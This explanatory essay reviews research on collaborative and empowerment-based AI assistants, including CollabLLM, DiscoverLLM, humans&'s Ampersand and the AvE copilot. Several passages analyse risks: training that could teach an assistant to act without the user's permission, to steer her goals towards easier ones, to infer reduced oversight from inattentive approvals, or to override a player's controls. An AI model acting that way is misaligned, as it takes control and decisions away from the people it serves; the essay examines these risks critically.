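The assistant that Jo and colleagues propose would recognise that she is writing an essay and hasn't found her subject. It might offer some directions, such as a mistake she made, a warning she gave too late or a colleague she misjudged, and ask what each brings to mind. When she settles on the warning, it would help her outline the essay, and only then write a draft. It would work as follows:

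1. The assistant classifies the domain, such as writing or coding, and identifies the stages that work in this domain usually goes through.
2. It infers which stage the person has reached from what she has already produced and how uncertain her prompt sounds.
3. It picks an action that suits the stage, and a format for it. Early on, this might be a side-by-side comparison of ideas, and later a full draft.
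4. When she finishes the stage, it returns to step 2 or asks her what to work on next.

The interface would show the user the domain and stage it had inferred and let her go back to an earlier stage. She could also start at any stage, so if she brought a full outline, the assistant could go straight to drafting.

The assistant will sometimes misjudge the stage. A student who needs to understand a maths problem and an engineer who only needs the answer may type the same words. Before replying, the assistant can ask for more context, and Jo and colleagues want it to minimise:

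expected cost of a wrong response + λ × cost of gathering more context

Suppose drafting the essay now has an expected loss of 6. Asking a question first would reduce this to 2 but use up 3 units of the nurse's patience. If λ is 1, the total loss from asking is 5, so the assistant should ask. If λ is 2, the total is 8, so it should write the draft. This is close to the value-of-information rule, except that the loss from a wrong response also includes later harm to the user, which Jo and colleagues admit is hard to measure. The developer sets λ and so decides how much of the nurse's patience a better essay is worth.

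### What the paper tested

*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* is a position paper. Jo and colleagues did not build this assistant, but they tested two existing models on 11 prompts about writing, studying, maths and coding. The models were CollabLLM, which learned from long simulated conversations, and STaR-GATE, the model trained to interview simulated people. Jo and colleagues ran each prompt with and without background information about the user and judged the answers themselves.

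CollabLLM often gave a complete solution too early. A beginner's program was meant to add the numbers from 1 to 10 but printed 9. CollabLLM fixed the printing error without explaining that the loop also stopped one number short. STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions instead of helping. It asked the same beginner which parts of the code were most interesting. When someone wanted a paragraph improved, it asked about their social life.

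These examples are fair criticisms of the two models, but the standard behind them isn't always clear. Jo and colleagues fault STaR-GATE for questioning a writer whose request for a book proposal was straightforward, yet their own ideal response starts with questions about what the publisher expects. One case may also be mixed up, because the answer that CollabLLM supposedly gave without background information mentions that the user's teacher never asked for an API, a fact that appears only in the background. Both models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the cases are weak evidence about the leading assistants of 2026.

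Jo and colleagues did not involve any users, so they did not measure whether people lose anything when an assistant drafts too early, how often that happens, or whether their proposed assistant would do better. They also did not calculate any of their three scores.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether an interface can make people think for themselves. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to reason about it, such as a checklist that a doctor completes before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. (Gajos later co-founded CHARM, the Harvard centre.)

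For each photo of a meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but it misidentified the ingredient to replace a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation and in some cases a confidence level. Others had to click a button, make their own decision, or wait 30 seconds before they saw it.

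| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

The forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI for this choice, but people still did far worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy across all questions also didn't rise. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, people followed the AI's wrong suggestion 26% of the time with a forcing function and 30% without, but the difference was not significant.

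Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences were not significant. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is clearer evidence of a trade-off. A developer who trained an assistant on ratings like these could end up removing the features that protect people from its mistakes.

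Forcing functions may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of participants who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, which was not a significant increase. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, so the gap appeared only on the harder measure, getting both choices right.

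In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

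The people who examined the assumptions missed the fewest errors. They did significantly better than those who considered a changed step, but not significantly better than those who had no prompt, so the study doesn't establish that the prompt helped. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results, but in a model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, their odds of doing so were less than half those of people with no prompt. The two analyses also conflict on whether people did better on plans with errors or without, so the outcome may have been coded backwards in one of them. Participants found the two prompts together the most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly reduce the errors they missed.

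The tasks in both experiments had right answers, so researchers could count mistakes. Nobody can mark the nurse's choice of essay subject that way. A pause might help her notice a false claim about her experience without helping her discover which lesson she wants to write about.

### Values that a ranking leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right target even when people have settled ones. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people act to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and that an AI system is aligned if it does what people prefer.

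They object to the first assumption because a ranking, like a rater's label, leaves out the reasons behind it and most of what a value means to someone. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that they lack the common scale a utility function requires. For example, the nurse may care about both looking after patients and running a ward well, without any number of well-run rotas being equal in value to comforting one patient.

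Defenders of utility theory reply that people who don't rank things consistently can be exploited, as in the money pump. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on arguments that a rational agent need not follow the theory. The student with the two bets, for instance, could refuse any trade that would leave him worse off than when he started. Consistency also doesn't make preferences acceptable, since a cruel person's preferences can be consistent.

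They would instead align an assistant with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. This fits the nurse's situation quite well. A good careers adviser knows how to treat an undecided client without calculating what she "really" wants. But at present the companies mostly write the standards. Any plausible standard for an assistant would also require it to respect the user's choices, so it would still have to find out what they are.

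### Requests that need no exploring

Many requests are fully formed. If the nurse wants her CV turned into a PDF, or knows what her letter should say, an assistant that offers her directions to consider wastes her time. The proposed routing allows for such requests, but only if the assistant recognises them. Jo and colleagues do not estimate how common unformed aims are.

Kim and colleagues examined 75 conversations in which people wrote a story, poem or personal essay with an AI model, and found only four in which someone genuinely reversed a preference. This is a little evidence that people's wishes don't change constantly. It doesn't show that people had those wishes before they started writing, and the participants spent only about 15 minutes on a task with little at stake for them.

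Friction can also be paternalistic. Jo and colleagues accept that people tend to prefer fast replies and that some won't welcome encouragement to reflect. A developer who sets λ low is deciding that the nurse should think harder about her essay, when she might rather spend the evening with her family. A button that lets her see the suggestion whenever she likes leaves her more control than a 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three designs, so there is no clear evidence that the more coercive ones work better. An assistant could offer its directions alongside an option to skip to a draft, though people in a hurry may well skip the thinking when they need it most.

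### Modelling aims that are still forming

Researchers who favour the mathematical approach can reply that an unformed aim is just another kind of uncertainty. *DiscoverLLM* attempts to train on it. Each simulated user has a tree of aims that runs from general to specific, such as a poem with an animal, then a pet, then a cat. At the start, the user knows only the most general aims and can't state the others. The user discovers a more specific aim when the assistant asks about it directly or shows something that satisfies it, and near misses can also reveal it gradually. The assistant earns a point for each aim the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long reply.

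Kim and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models this way. In creative writing, the best version of one uncovered 45% of the scored aims, compared with 39% for the same model given only a prompt to help users explore. In technical writing, the other model did no better than its untrained version. CollabLLM did slightly worse than the untrained model it was built on, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that these users couldn't answer.

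The 75 people in the user study each worked with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. Each model had about 25 users, so the gap between 84% and 80% amounts to one participant. Some participants said the trained model anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

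Kim and colleagues say they model "discovery rather than construction". The tree exists before the conversation starts, so the assistant can only reveal what the user was already disposed to want. As in an assistance game, the assistant has to find a fixed goal, but here the user can't see all of it either. If people instead construct their aims from whatever the assistant shows them, the same reward would reinforce the assistant for instilling those aims.

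An experiment could help show whether people discover their preferences or construct them as they work. Researchers could give people the same essay task, show them different first drafts at random, and let them revise for as long as they liked. If people are discovering what they want, their final preferences should be similar whichever draft they saw. If they are constructing it, their final preferences should vary with the draft, and an assistant trained to satisfy those preferences would have helped shape them.

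## Training assistants on long conversations with simulated users

The nurse usually needs several exchanges with the assistant to discover or construct her preferences. Standard training rewards only one exchange, while multi-turn training rewards the result of the whole conversation. Its supporters think a model learns to collaborate by practising, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing whole games. Practice with real people would be slow and expensive, and the early attempts would be bad, so the assistant usually practises with a user simulator, a model that plays the user.

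### Why a guess can beat a question

Suppose raters compare two replies to the nurse's request for a letter, one a complete draft that guesses at her circumstances and the other a question about whether the hospital already knows her. If raters pick the draft 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rule gives it a reward 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 80/20) higher than the question's. Reinforcement learning run to its optimum then multiplies the odds of a draft by exp(1.39/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model that was equally likely to draft or ask before training would draft 80% of the time if β is 1 and 94% if β is 0.5.

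Suppose the guessed draft suits her 40% of the time, while a letter written after she answers suits her 90% of the time. Raters judge the reply before that difference appears, as Zhang and colleagues noted, so it doesn't affect the training.

A reward for the final letter would reflect the difference. Asking would score 0.8, even after subtracting 0.1 for the trouble of answering, while guessing would score 0.4. If her request were so clear that the first draft suited her 95% of the time, asking could score at most 0.9, and the model should just write the letter. Rewarding the whole conversation therefore favors asking only when the answer is expected to improve the letter enough to outweigh the trouble of answering, so it doesn't simply teach a model to ask more.

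Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how badly assistants perform when a request arrives in pieces. They split the instructions for tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and maths problems, into fragments. A simulated user gave the general aim first and then revealed at most one more fragment per turn. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because eight melt each hour and he gains only 12. If the simulated user mentions the melting last, the assistant may already have answered three hours.

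Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in fragments over several turns than when they arrived all at once. In a control condition that put all the fragments into a single message, the models did about 95% as well as with the original wording, so most of the drop came from spreading the fragments over several turns rather than from splitting the instructions.

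The researchers ran each task repeatedly and measured two kinds of decline separately. Aptitude, the score a model reached in its best tenth of attempts, fell by about 15%. Unreliability, the gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same task with the same information, rose by 112%. Models often gave a full answer before they had enough information, then built on it even after later messages showed it was wrong. Reasoning models did no better, and removing the randomness from the models' replies did not solve the problem.

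These results fit the argument about single-reply rewards but don't establish it, because Laban and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training. The simulated user also revealed one fragment per turn whatever the assistant did, so a good question couldn't speed things up much. The newest models in the experiment date from the first half of 2025, so the 39% figure may not hold for assistants in late 2026.

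### CollabLLM, step by step

A direct way to test the argument is to change the reward and see whether the model behaves differently. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) did this in *CollabLLM*, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their method scores a reply by what tends to happen after it:

1. The model reads a conversation so far and writes a candidate reply.
2. A second language model, which has been told what the user is trying to produce, responds as the user. The two continue for a few exchanges. The team runs this several times, because the same reply can lead to different conversations.
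3. The system scores each whole conversation, including the part before the reply, and averages the scores.
4. Training makes replies with high averages more likely. One version pairs a better reply with a worse one and trains on the pair with DPO. Others have the model write and score new replies as training goes on.

The score in step 3 has three parts:

score(conversation) = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interaction rating

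Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the middle term penalises long conversations, with a maximum penalty of 1. Another language model gives the interaction rating.

Here is how it might work for the nurse's letter, with invented scores for three continuations of each reply:

| First reply | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
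| Writes a draft | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asks if the hospital knows her | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The draft happens to suit her in the first continuation, so running only that one would have shown a tie. In the other two, she spends the conversation repairing it. Three continuations are still a small sample. If scores typically vary by 0.4 around their average, an average of three is uncertain by about 0.23, and halving that would take 12 continuations. More continuations take more computing time. Comparing two replies over three continuations of two exchanges each takes 12 simulated exchanges, and a training run makes this comparison many thousands of times.

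Wu and colleagues tested the model on document writing, coding and maths. With simulated users, its task performance averaged 18.5% higher than the baselines', and language models judging the conversations rated its interactivity 46.3% higher.

The researchers also ran a study with 201 people recruited online. Each person wrote a document, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with one of three assistants, without being told which: CollabLLM, the Llama model it was built on, or the same Llama model with a prompt telling it to be proactive. Each conversation had to last at least eight turns. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time.

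People also worked faster with CollabLLM than with the prompted model, which tended to ask unnecessary questions. This comparison is the more interesting one because anyone can add a prompt, and it suggests that training on simulated conversations taught the model something about when a question is worth asking. However, each group had only about 67 people if the researchers divided them evenly.

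The study is better evidence than most in this area because real people used the assistant, and the gain from simulated training carried over to them. But they gave their ratings as soon as they finished writing, so the study can't detect the false satisfaction that Jo and colleagues describe.

CollabLLM's simulated users also know what they want from the start. In the document task, their target is an existing article, and task success is measured by how many word sequences the finished text shares with it. A conversation that led the writer to a better idea would score worse because the text would be less like the target. This probably helps explain why CollabLLM did badly with Kim and colleagues' simulated users, who still had to discover their aims.

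### Practising when to speak up

CollabLLM learns what to say once a person has asked for something. A phone assistant that offers unprompted reminders and suggestions also has to learn when to stay quiet, and people who find it intrusive may turn it off before it has learned anything about them. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu et al., February 2026) proposed having the assistant interact with simulated people first, so that it makes its early mistakes with them instead of with real users.

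They created 1,000 personas from a pool matched to census data and simulated a week of daily activities for each. At each opportunity, the assistant decides whether to say anything and, if so, how to say it and how much to do on its own. The researchers sort the personas' preferences into five categories:

| Category | What the assistant learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | When an interruption is welcome | Mention deliveries only after 6 pm on weekdays |
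| Domain priorities | What matters most to the user | Put saving energy ahead of convenience |
| Autonomy | How much the user wants to control | Ask before any purchase over $50 |
| Communication style | Tone and detail | Keep it brief and skip the explanations |
| Context | How behaviour should vary by place | Use different lighting in the bedroom and living room |

Training has two stages. The model first learns from all the personas how people tend to express such preferences. It then adapts to its actual owner on her device, using simple feedback, so nobody has to collect her logs or retrain a model for her.

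The second stage uses activation steering. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that influences what it writes next. Steering adds another list to them:

new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

A common way to find a vector for brevity is to average a model's activations over brief replies and subtract the average over long ones. Increasing α, the multiplier on this vector, makes the replies briefer, and setting it to zero restores the original behaviour. Because the model's weights stay the same, the method needs little enough compute to run on a phone.

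In simulations, Xuan and colleagues found that on-device steering performed about as well as RLHF, and that the trained assistant made better decisions about timing than an untuned model. They then tested it on 34 people, using scenarios that resembled mobile phone use. Participants preferred the personalised assistant's responses more often than the alternatives, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. Some of that rise could come from getting used to the assistant, so the direct comparison of responses is stronger evidence. The scenarios also couldn't test how people react to being interrupted while they are concentrating.

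Learning preferences in the autonomy category requires some caution. An assistant that learns how much control a user wants can save her from repeating it, but it can also misread her behaviour. If the nurse approves ten small calendar changes without reading them, she may be happy to delegate them, or she may just have been on a busy shift. If the assistant concludes that it no longer needs to ask her, it reduces her control over the task because of her inattention.

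### A company built around collaboration

The largest commercial investment in this approach is in humans&, a company founded in San Francisco in 2025. It raised $480 million at a valuation of about $4.48 billion before it had a public product, according to *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* (Johnivan, 2026). Its five founders include Andi Peng, who worked on Claude at Anthropic; Eric Zelikman, who worked on Grok at xAI; and Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor who helped develop GATE and STaR-GATE.

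Peng has contrasted the company's purpose with that of Anthropic, her former employer. She told the *New York Times* that Anthropic was proud of how many hours its models could work alone, whereas "I think of machines and humans as complementary." Futurism quoted her remarks in *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*, a title that suggests the publication distrusts such statements from AI companies.

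The company is betting that an assistant can't collaborate well without understanding the people involved. Liberal.gr's *Humans&* reports that Zelikman, the chief executive, has said the model will learn to ask meaningful questions, remember context over long periods, and understand people's motives and relationships with each other. His example, recounted in Tom's Hardware Italia's *Coordinare gli sforzi IA in azienda, questo serve per il successo*, is the exhausting process of choosing the company's logo. Groups usually make such decisions by getting everyone into a room and drawing out their opinions. He wants the model to help by asking questions as a colleague would.

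This goes further than CollabLLM, which deals with one user and one document. Tom's Hardware Italia reports that another founder, Yuchen He, said the company will use reinforcement learning over long periods, with several people and AI systems interacting at once. Felicis, a venture capital firm that invested in the company, makes the same argument against short-term rewards. It says existing methods train a model to pursue the best immediate result, while a group's success depends on how its actions work out over time.

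Longer periods make training harder. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 per exchange, a result that arrives 20 exchanges later counts for 12% of its value, and one that arrives 200 exchanges later counts for practically nothing. Raising the factor to 0.99 makes the result after 200 exchanges count for 13%. But the training algorithm then has to estimate which of the 200 replies contributed to that result, when the user's own decisions and luck also affected it.

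### Ampersand and its tutor

On 20 October 2026, humans& introduced Ampersand v0.1, followed later that month by Ampersand Tutor. It trained both against Persimmon, its own user simulator. The company's evidence for Ampersand includes simulations spanning multiple months, whereas CollabLLM looks only a few exchanges ahead. All of the results are the company's own and come from simulated users, so they can't show that real people would get the same benefit. Their value depends on how closely Persimmon resembles people.

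The company reports two weaknesses. Ampersand gives users coaching they don't want, and it scored less well on Teamwork, even though the company was founded to improve teamwork.

A reward that extends over months could easily produce that coaching, though there are other possible causes. Suppose showing the nurse how to structure an application takes ten minutes tonight and saves her five minutes on each of her next six applications. A reward for tonight's letter alone counts the lesson as a ten-minute loss, while a reward for the whole period counts it as a 20-minute gain. The second calculation is right only if she writes those six applications and wants to spend tonight learning. If the simulated user always goes on to apply again and never loses patience, the model will learn that coaching nearly always increases the reward.

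A tutor's job is to coach, and the difficulty is knowing how much help to give. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, released a preview of Ampersand Tutor in August. It scored 0.754 on a benchmark called TutorMoments, compared with 0.500 for the model it started from. For the benchmark, experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real one-to-one sessions from an American tutoring programme and marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to start and pushing the student to do more of the reasoning. A language model receives the transcript up to one of these moments and takes over as the tutor, with another language model playing the student.

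The benchmark is designed to avoid a mistake in earlier ones, which Bowie, Ribeiro and colleagues describe in the TutorMoments paper. Other tests check whether a tutor avoids giving away answers or provides step-by-step support, but not whether that was right for the student at the time. A tutor could score well by refusing to give any answers, even to a student who was completely stuck.

This makes 0.754 more informative than a score for asking many questions would be. Teachers identified the decisions in real lessons. But the real student's responses end where the model takes over, so nobody can check whether she would have solved the next problem alone after the tutor's reply. A simulated student's improvement depends on how the model simulating her represents learning.

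### What "the user achieved more" leaves out

Multi-turn training needs a measure of how well the conversation went, and the natural one is whether the user got what she came for. This is clearly better than measuring whether a rater liked the next reply, but it is still a poor measure of whether the user stayed in control.

Suppose the nurse gets an interview in two simulated conversations. In one, the assistant sends her application as soon as it is ready. In the other, it shows her the final version and waits for her approval, which adds 300 tokens. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, CollabLLM's formula scores the second conversation 0.03 lower, unless the judge that rates the interaction credits the assistant for asking. Reinforcement learning responds to even small differences when they are consistent, so a model could gradually learn to stop asking. A designer who anticipated this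 could prevent it by heavily penalizing acting without permission.

The measure also doesn't account for who did the work. An assistant that writes the whole application and one that helps her write it get the same task score if the applications are equally good. Helping her write it may leave her better able to apply for the next job, and a longer simulation could capture some of that benefit. But if the simulated assistant is always available, she never needs to manage without it, and her independence adds nothing to the score.

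Her goals are harder still. If the simulator's instructions give her the goal of becoming a ward manager, a conversation in which she realises she would rather go on nursing patients counts as a failure. The designer could let simulated users change their minds and score the assistant on their final goals. But the assistant could then get a higher score by steering her towards something easier to achieve, such as a post that nobody else has applied for. Averaging the scores for her original and final goals would still partly penalise useful changes of mind and partly reward manipulation.

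The founders offer a partial answer when they describe what the AI is for. Peng's complementary machine is supposed to leave the person with a part to play, and Zelikman told the *New York Times* that AI could "allow people to do more together". But that describes output, and a team can do more while one of its members decides less. Felicis, an investor, writes that the company's AI will be "able to plan and set goals like we do". An investor's announcement is weak evidence of how anyone trains a model, but an assistant that sets goals could start setting the nurse's.

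The *New York Times* also interviewed Shneiderman about the company. In remarks that Futurism quotes, he instead emphasizes "the fundamental principle of ensuring human control", to which he traces human-centred design. By his standard, it would matter whether users can refuse Ampersand's coaching and have it stop, however much it helps them.

The company's admission about coaching is more useful here than its statements of purpose, because humans& accepts that unwanted coaching is a fault even when the advice would help the user achieve more. In training, simulated users could start with different wishes about being taught, and the assistant could lose points for ignoring them. Developers could also remove the assistant for the last application and see how the user does alone, although a simulated nurse will only have learned something if the simulator models how people learn.

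## Aiming at what a person is able to do

Rewarding an assistant for what the nurse achieved requires specifying a goal for her, and whoever specifies it may get it wrong. Some researchers would leave the goal out and train the assistant to increase what she is able to achieve, whatever she then decides to do. This suits someone torn between two jobs, because the assistant can help her keep both applications open without working out which job she prefers.

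### Counting the outcomes a person can choose between

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Three computer scientists, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced it in 2005 as the maximum mutual information between actions and later states:

empowerment = max over p(actions) of [H(later state) − H(later state | actions)]

H is entropy, as in the formula for choosing questions. The first term is the uncertainty about what will happen, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The maximum is taken over every way she could mix her actions, so the measure depends on what she could do rather than what she usually does.

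Suppose she can walk from a hallway into any of four rooms. If she picks each room equally often, the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The second is zero because she always ends up in the room she picked, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a locked door leaves her only two rooms, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An assistant that unlocks the door restores the lost bit without knowing which room she wants.

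The second term matters when things happen that she doesn't control. If a lift ignores its buttons and stops at one of four floors at random, knowing which button she pressed doesn't help predict where she will end up, so both terms are 2 bits and her empowerment is zero.

The maximum also includes actions she would never think of. If a keypad code opens the locked door, the formula counts the rooms behind it even if she doesn't know the code.

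### Clearing the way without guessing the destination

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe a hallway where heavy objects block a person's way. A robot could carry her to the other end or move the objects so that she can walk. They wanted an assistant that would clear the path, and compared it with one that infers the person's goal.

In their simulation, a person on a grid walked towards a goal square but couldn't move the blocks around her. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. It estimated her empowerment from the number of different positions that she and the blocks reached in 1,000 random trials. These are the results when blocks surrounded her in the middle of the grid:

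| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither of them moved again. When the simulated person started in a corner, goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time, so its disadvantage depends heavily on the situation.

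Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the controls but couldn't see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot rewarded only for the game's outcome and 50 with one that also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so the bonus was based on how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random flights.

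People landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. They also said the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some said the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters. The study is therefore good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it gave them more control.

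When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A lander in the air can reach many more positions than one on the ground, so a copilot rewarded heavily enough for keeping options open will stop the player from landing.

### From grids to kitchens

Counting random outcomes works badly when there are many possible states. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues trained neural networks to predict later states, with and without the person's latest action as an input. The assistant receives a higher reward when including the action improves the prediction.

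Effective empowerment measures the influence of what a person actually does, whereas the original definition of empowerment takes the maximum over everything she could do. If she always walks into the kitchen, she still has 2 bits of empowerment by the original definition, but her effective empowerment is zero because her actions never vary.

Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. They did not test it with real people. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91.3, compared with 39.2 for one that inferred the cook's reward and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' method. It also scored highest in the other two kitchens. But in the cramped kitchen, both rival methods scored below an assistant that acted at random, which scored 69.3, so beating them shows little.

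They also prove that, under certain conditions, a person with high effective empowerment must get at least a certain reward on average:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β is how reliably the person acts on her goals. The proof covers the long run and assumes that she can eventually reach every state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The assumption about goals is a poor fit for someone writing a letter, since nearly every possible string of text is gibberish that nobody wants. The result is also an average over all her possible goals, so it guarantees nothing about the one she has.

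### Where a coding assistant should stop

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Such tools often start well but suggest too much, so the programmer accepts a long block and has to fix the part the tool got wrong. The team's solution is for the model to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

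To build the training data, they took attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and cut each one at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely each following stretch of code was. The team kept the longest stretch that satisfied:

−log₂ P(next i tokens | code so far) < η

The assistant was trained to write the longest stretch of code that is predictable enough, then stop. The threshold η limits how uncertain that stretch can be. At η = 0.32, the whole stretch must have a probability above 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of 90%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 54%, so the assistant writes three tokens and lets the programmer continue. The model that estimated these probabilities saw the code but not the problem it was meant to solve, so a choice that the problem made obvious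 could still get a low probability.

Empowerment depends on how much a person's actions can influence the future, and an action's influence can't exceed the uncertainty about the action itself. A programmer typing a predictable line of code has little influence over what the program becomes, so she loses little if an assistant types it for her.

When Gemma 3 simulated the programmer, this assistant nearly tripled the programmer's success rate compared with assistants trained on stretches of code chosen without regard to probability. Gemma 3 had also generated the code used as training data, which might have made its code easy to predict, but the method still did better when a Llama model simulated the programmer.

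The team then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person tried a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was the trained Llama model, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
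| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

All the differences that Ellis and colleagues tested here were significant, though the finding that 61% of people considered the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant could easily be due to chance. The study supports the idea that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It provides less evidence that people could do more with such an assistant, because these measures cover what they liked and kept, not whether their programs worked.

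The method also treats predictable choices as unimportant. Most applicants write in their cover letters that they are confident they would be an asset to the team. An assistant trained this way on letters would probably write that sentence for the nurse without stopping, even though she might never have chosen it. The rule can also make an assistant stop too early, for instance at a variable name, which is hard to predict but doesn't affect what the program does.

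### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment counts every outcome a person can choose between, including outcomes she doesn't care about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case where maximising empowerment would prevent a person from reaching her goal. She has one of four possible goals and three turns to reach it. One assistant lets her reach any one of the four goals on any one turn, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 = 3.7 bits of empowerment. Another assistant blocks every goal and gives her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. She can flip one switch or none on each turn, which is worth 3 bits a turn, so the second assistant gives her more empowerment, 9 bits in total.

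Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond to this kind of problem by putting goals back into the measure without guessing which one the person has. For each goal she might hold, they estimate the probability C that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. They then combine these:

power = log₂ Σ C(goal)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and the suggested value of ζ is 2. If she can reliably reach two rooms, her power is log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can reach four rooms but only half the time, each contributes 0.25, and her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The useless switches add nothing unless flipping them is one of the goals.

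Because C depends on how people actually behave, this measure can also fall when someone has too many options. If the assistant offers a menu and the person sometimes picks the wrong item, following the same kind of rule that Bradley–Terry uses for raters, the best number of items is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2 and β = 2, that is six, and the person would pick the item they wanted about 60% of the time. Channel capacity, the original measure, would be highest for the longest menu available.

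A harder case is a person who deliberately wants fewer options. Myers and colleagues don't want an assistant to stand in the way of a family that decides to have a child, even though the family can then travel to fewer places. The nurse would likewise close off other jobs by accepting one. Heitzig and Potham reply that their assistant may ask her to confirm an irreversible order but will eventually obey, because otherwise she couldn't reach the goal behind the order. In their example, where the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the assistant asks for one confirmation.

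That reply works if the list of goals includes the commitment she wants to make. Someone still has to write the list and the model of how people behave, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate versions of both. Their paper is also theoretical, and nobody has yet tested its predictions about the assistant with real people.

### When she just wants it done

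If the nurse wants her CV as a PDF, she doesn't need more options. Ellis and colleagues can reply that an assistant should take an action when it can predict that she would take it herself. That covers the PDF, but not someone who asks for a whole letter and doesn't much mind what it says. The letter involves many choices the assistant can't predict, and stopping at each one would be exhausting for the user.

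The paper's own study suggests that people tolerate a good deal of guessing. The simulations used η = 0.32, but people in a pilot tended to prefer η = 4, which lets the assistant write a stretch of text even when that stretch has a probability of only about 6%. Users would have more control over how much the assistant decides for them if they could change this number themselves.

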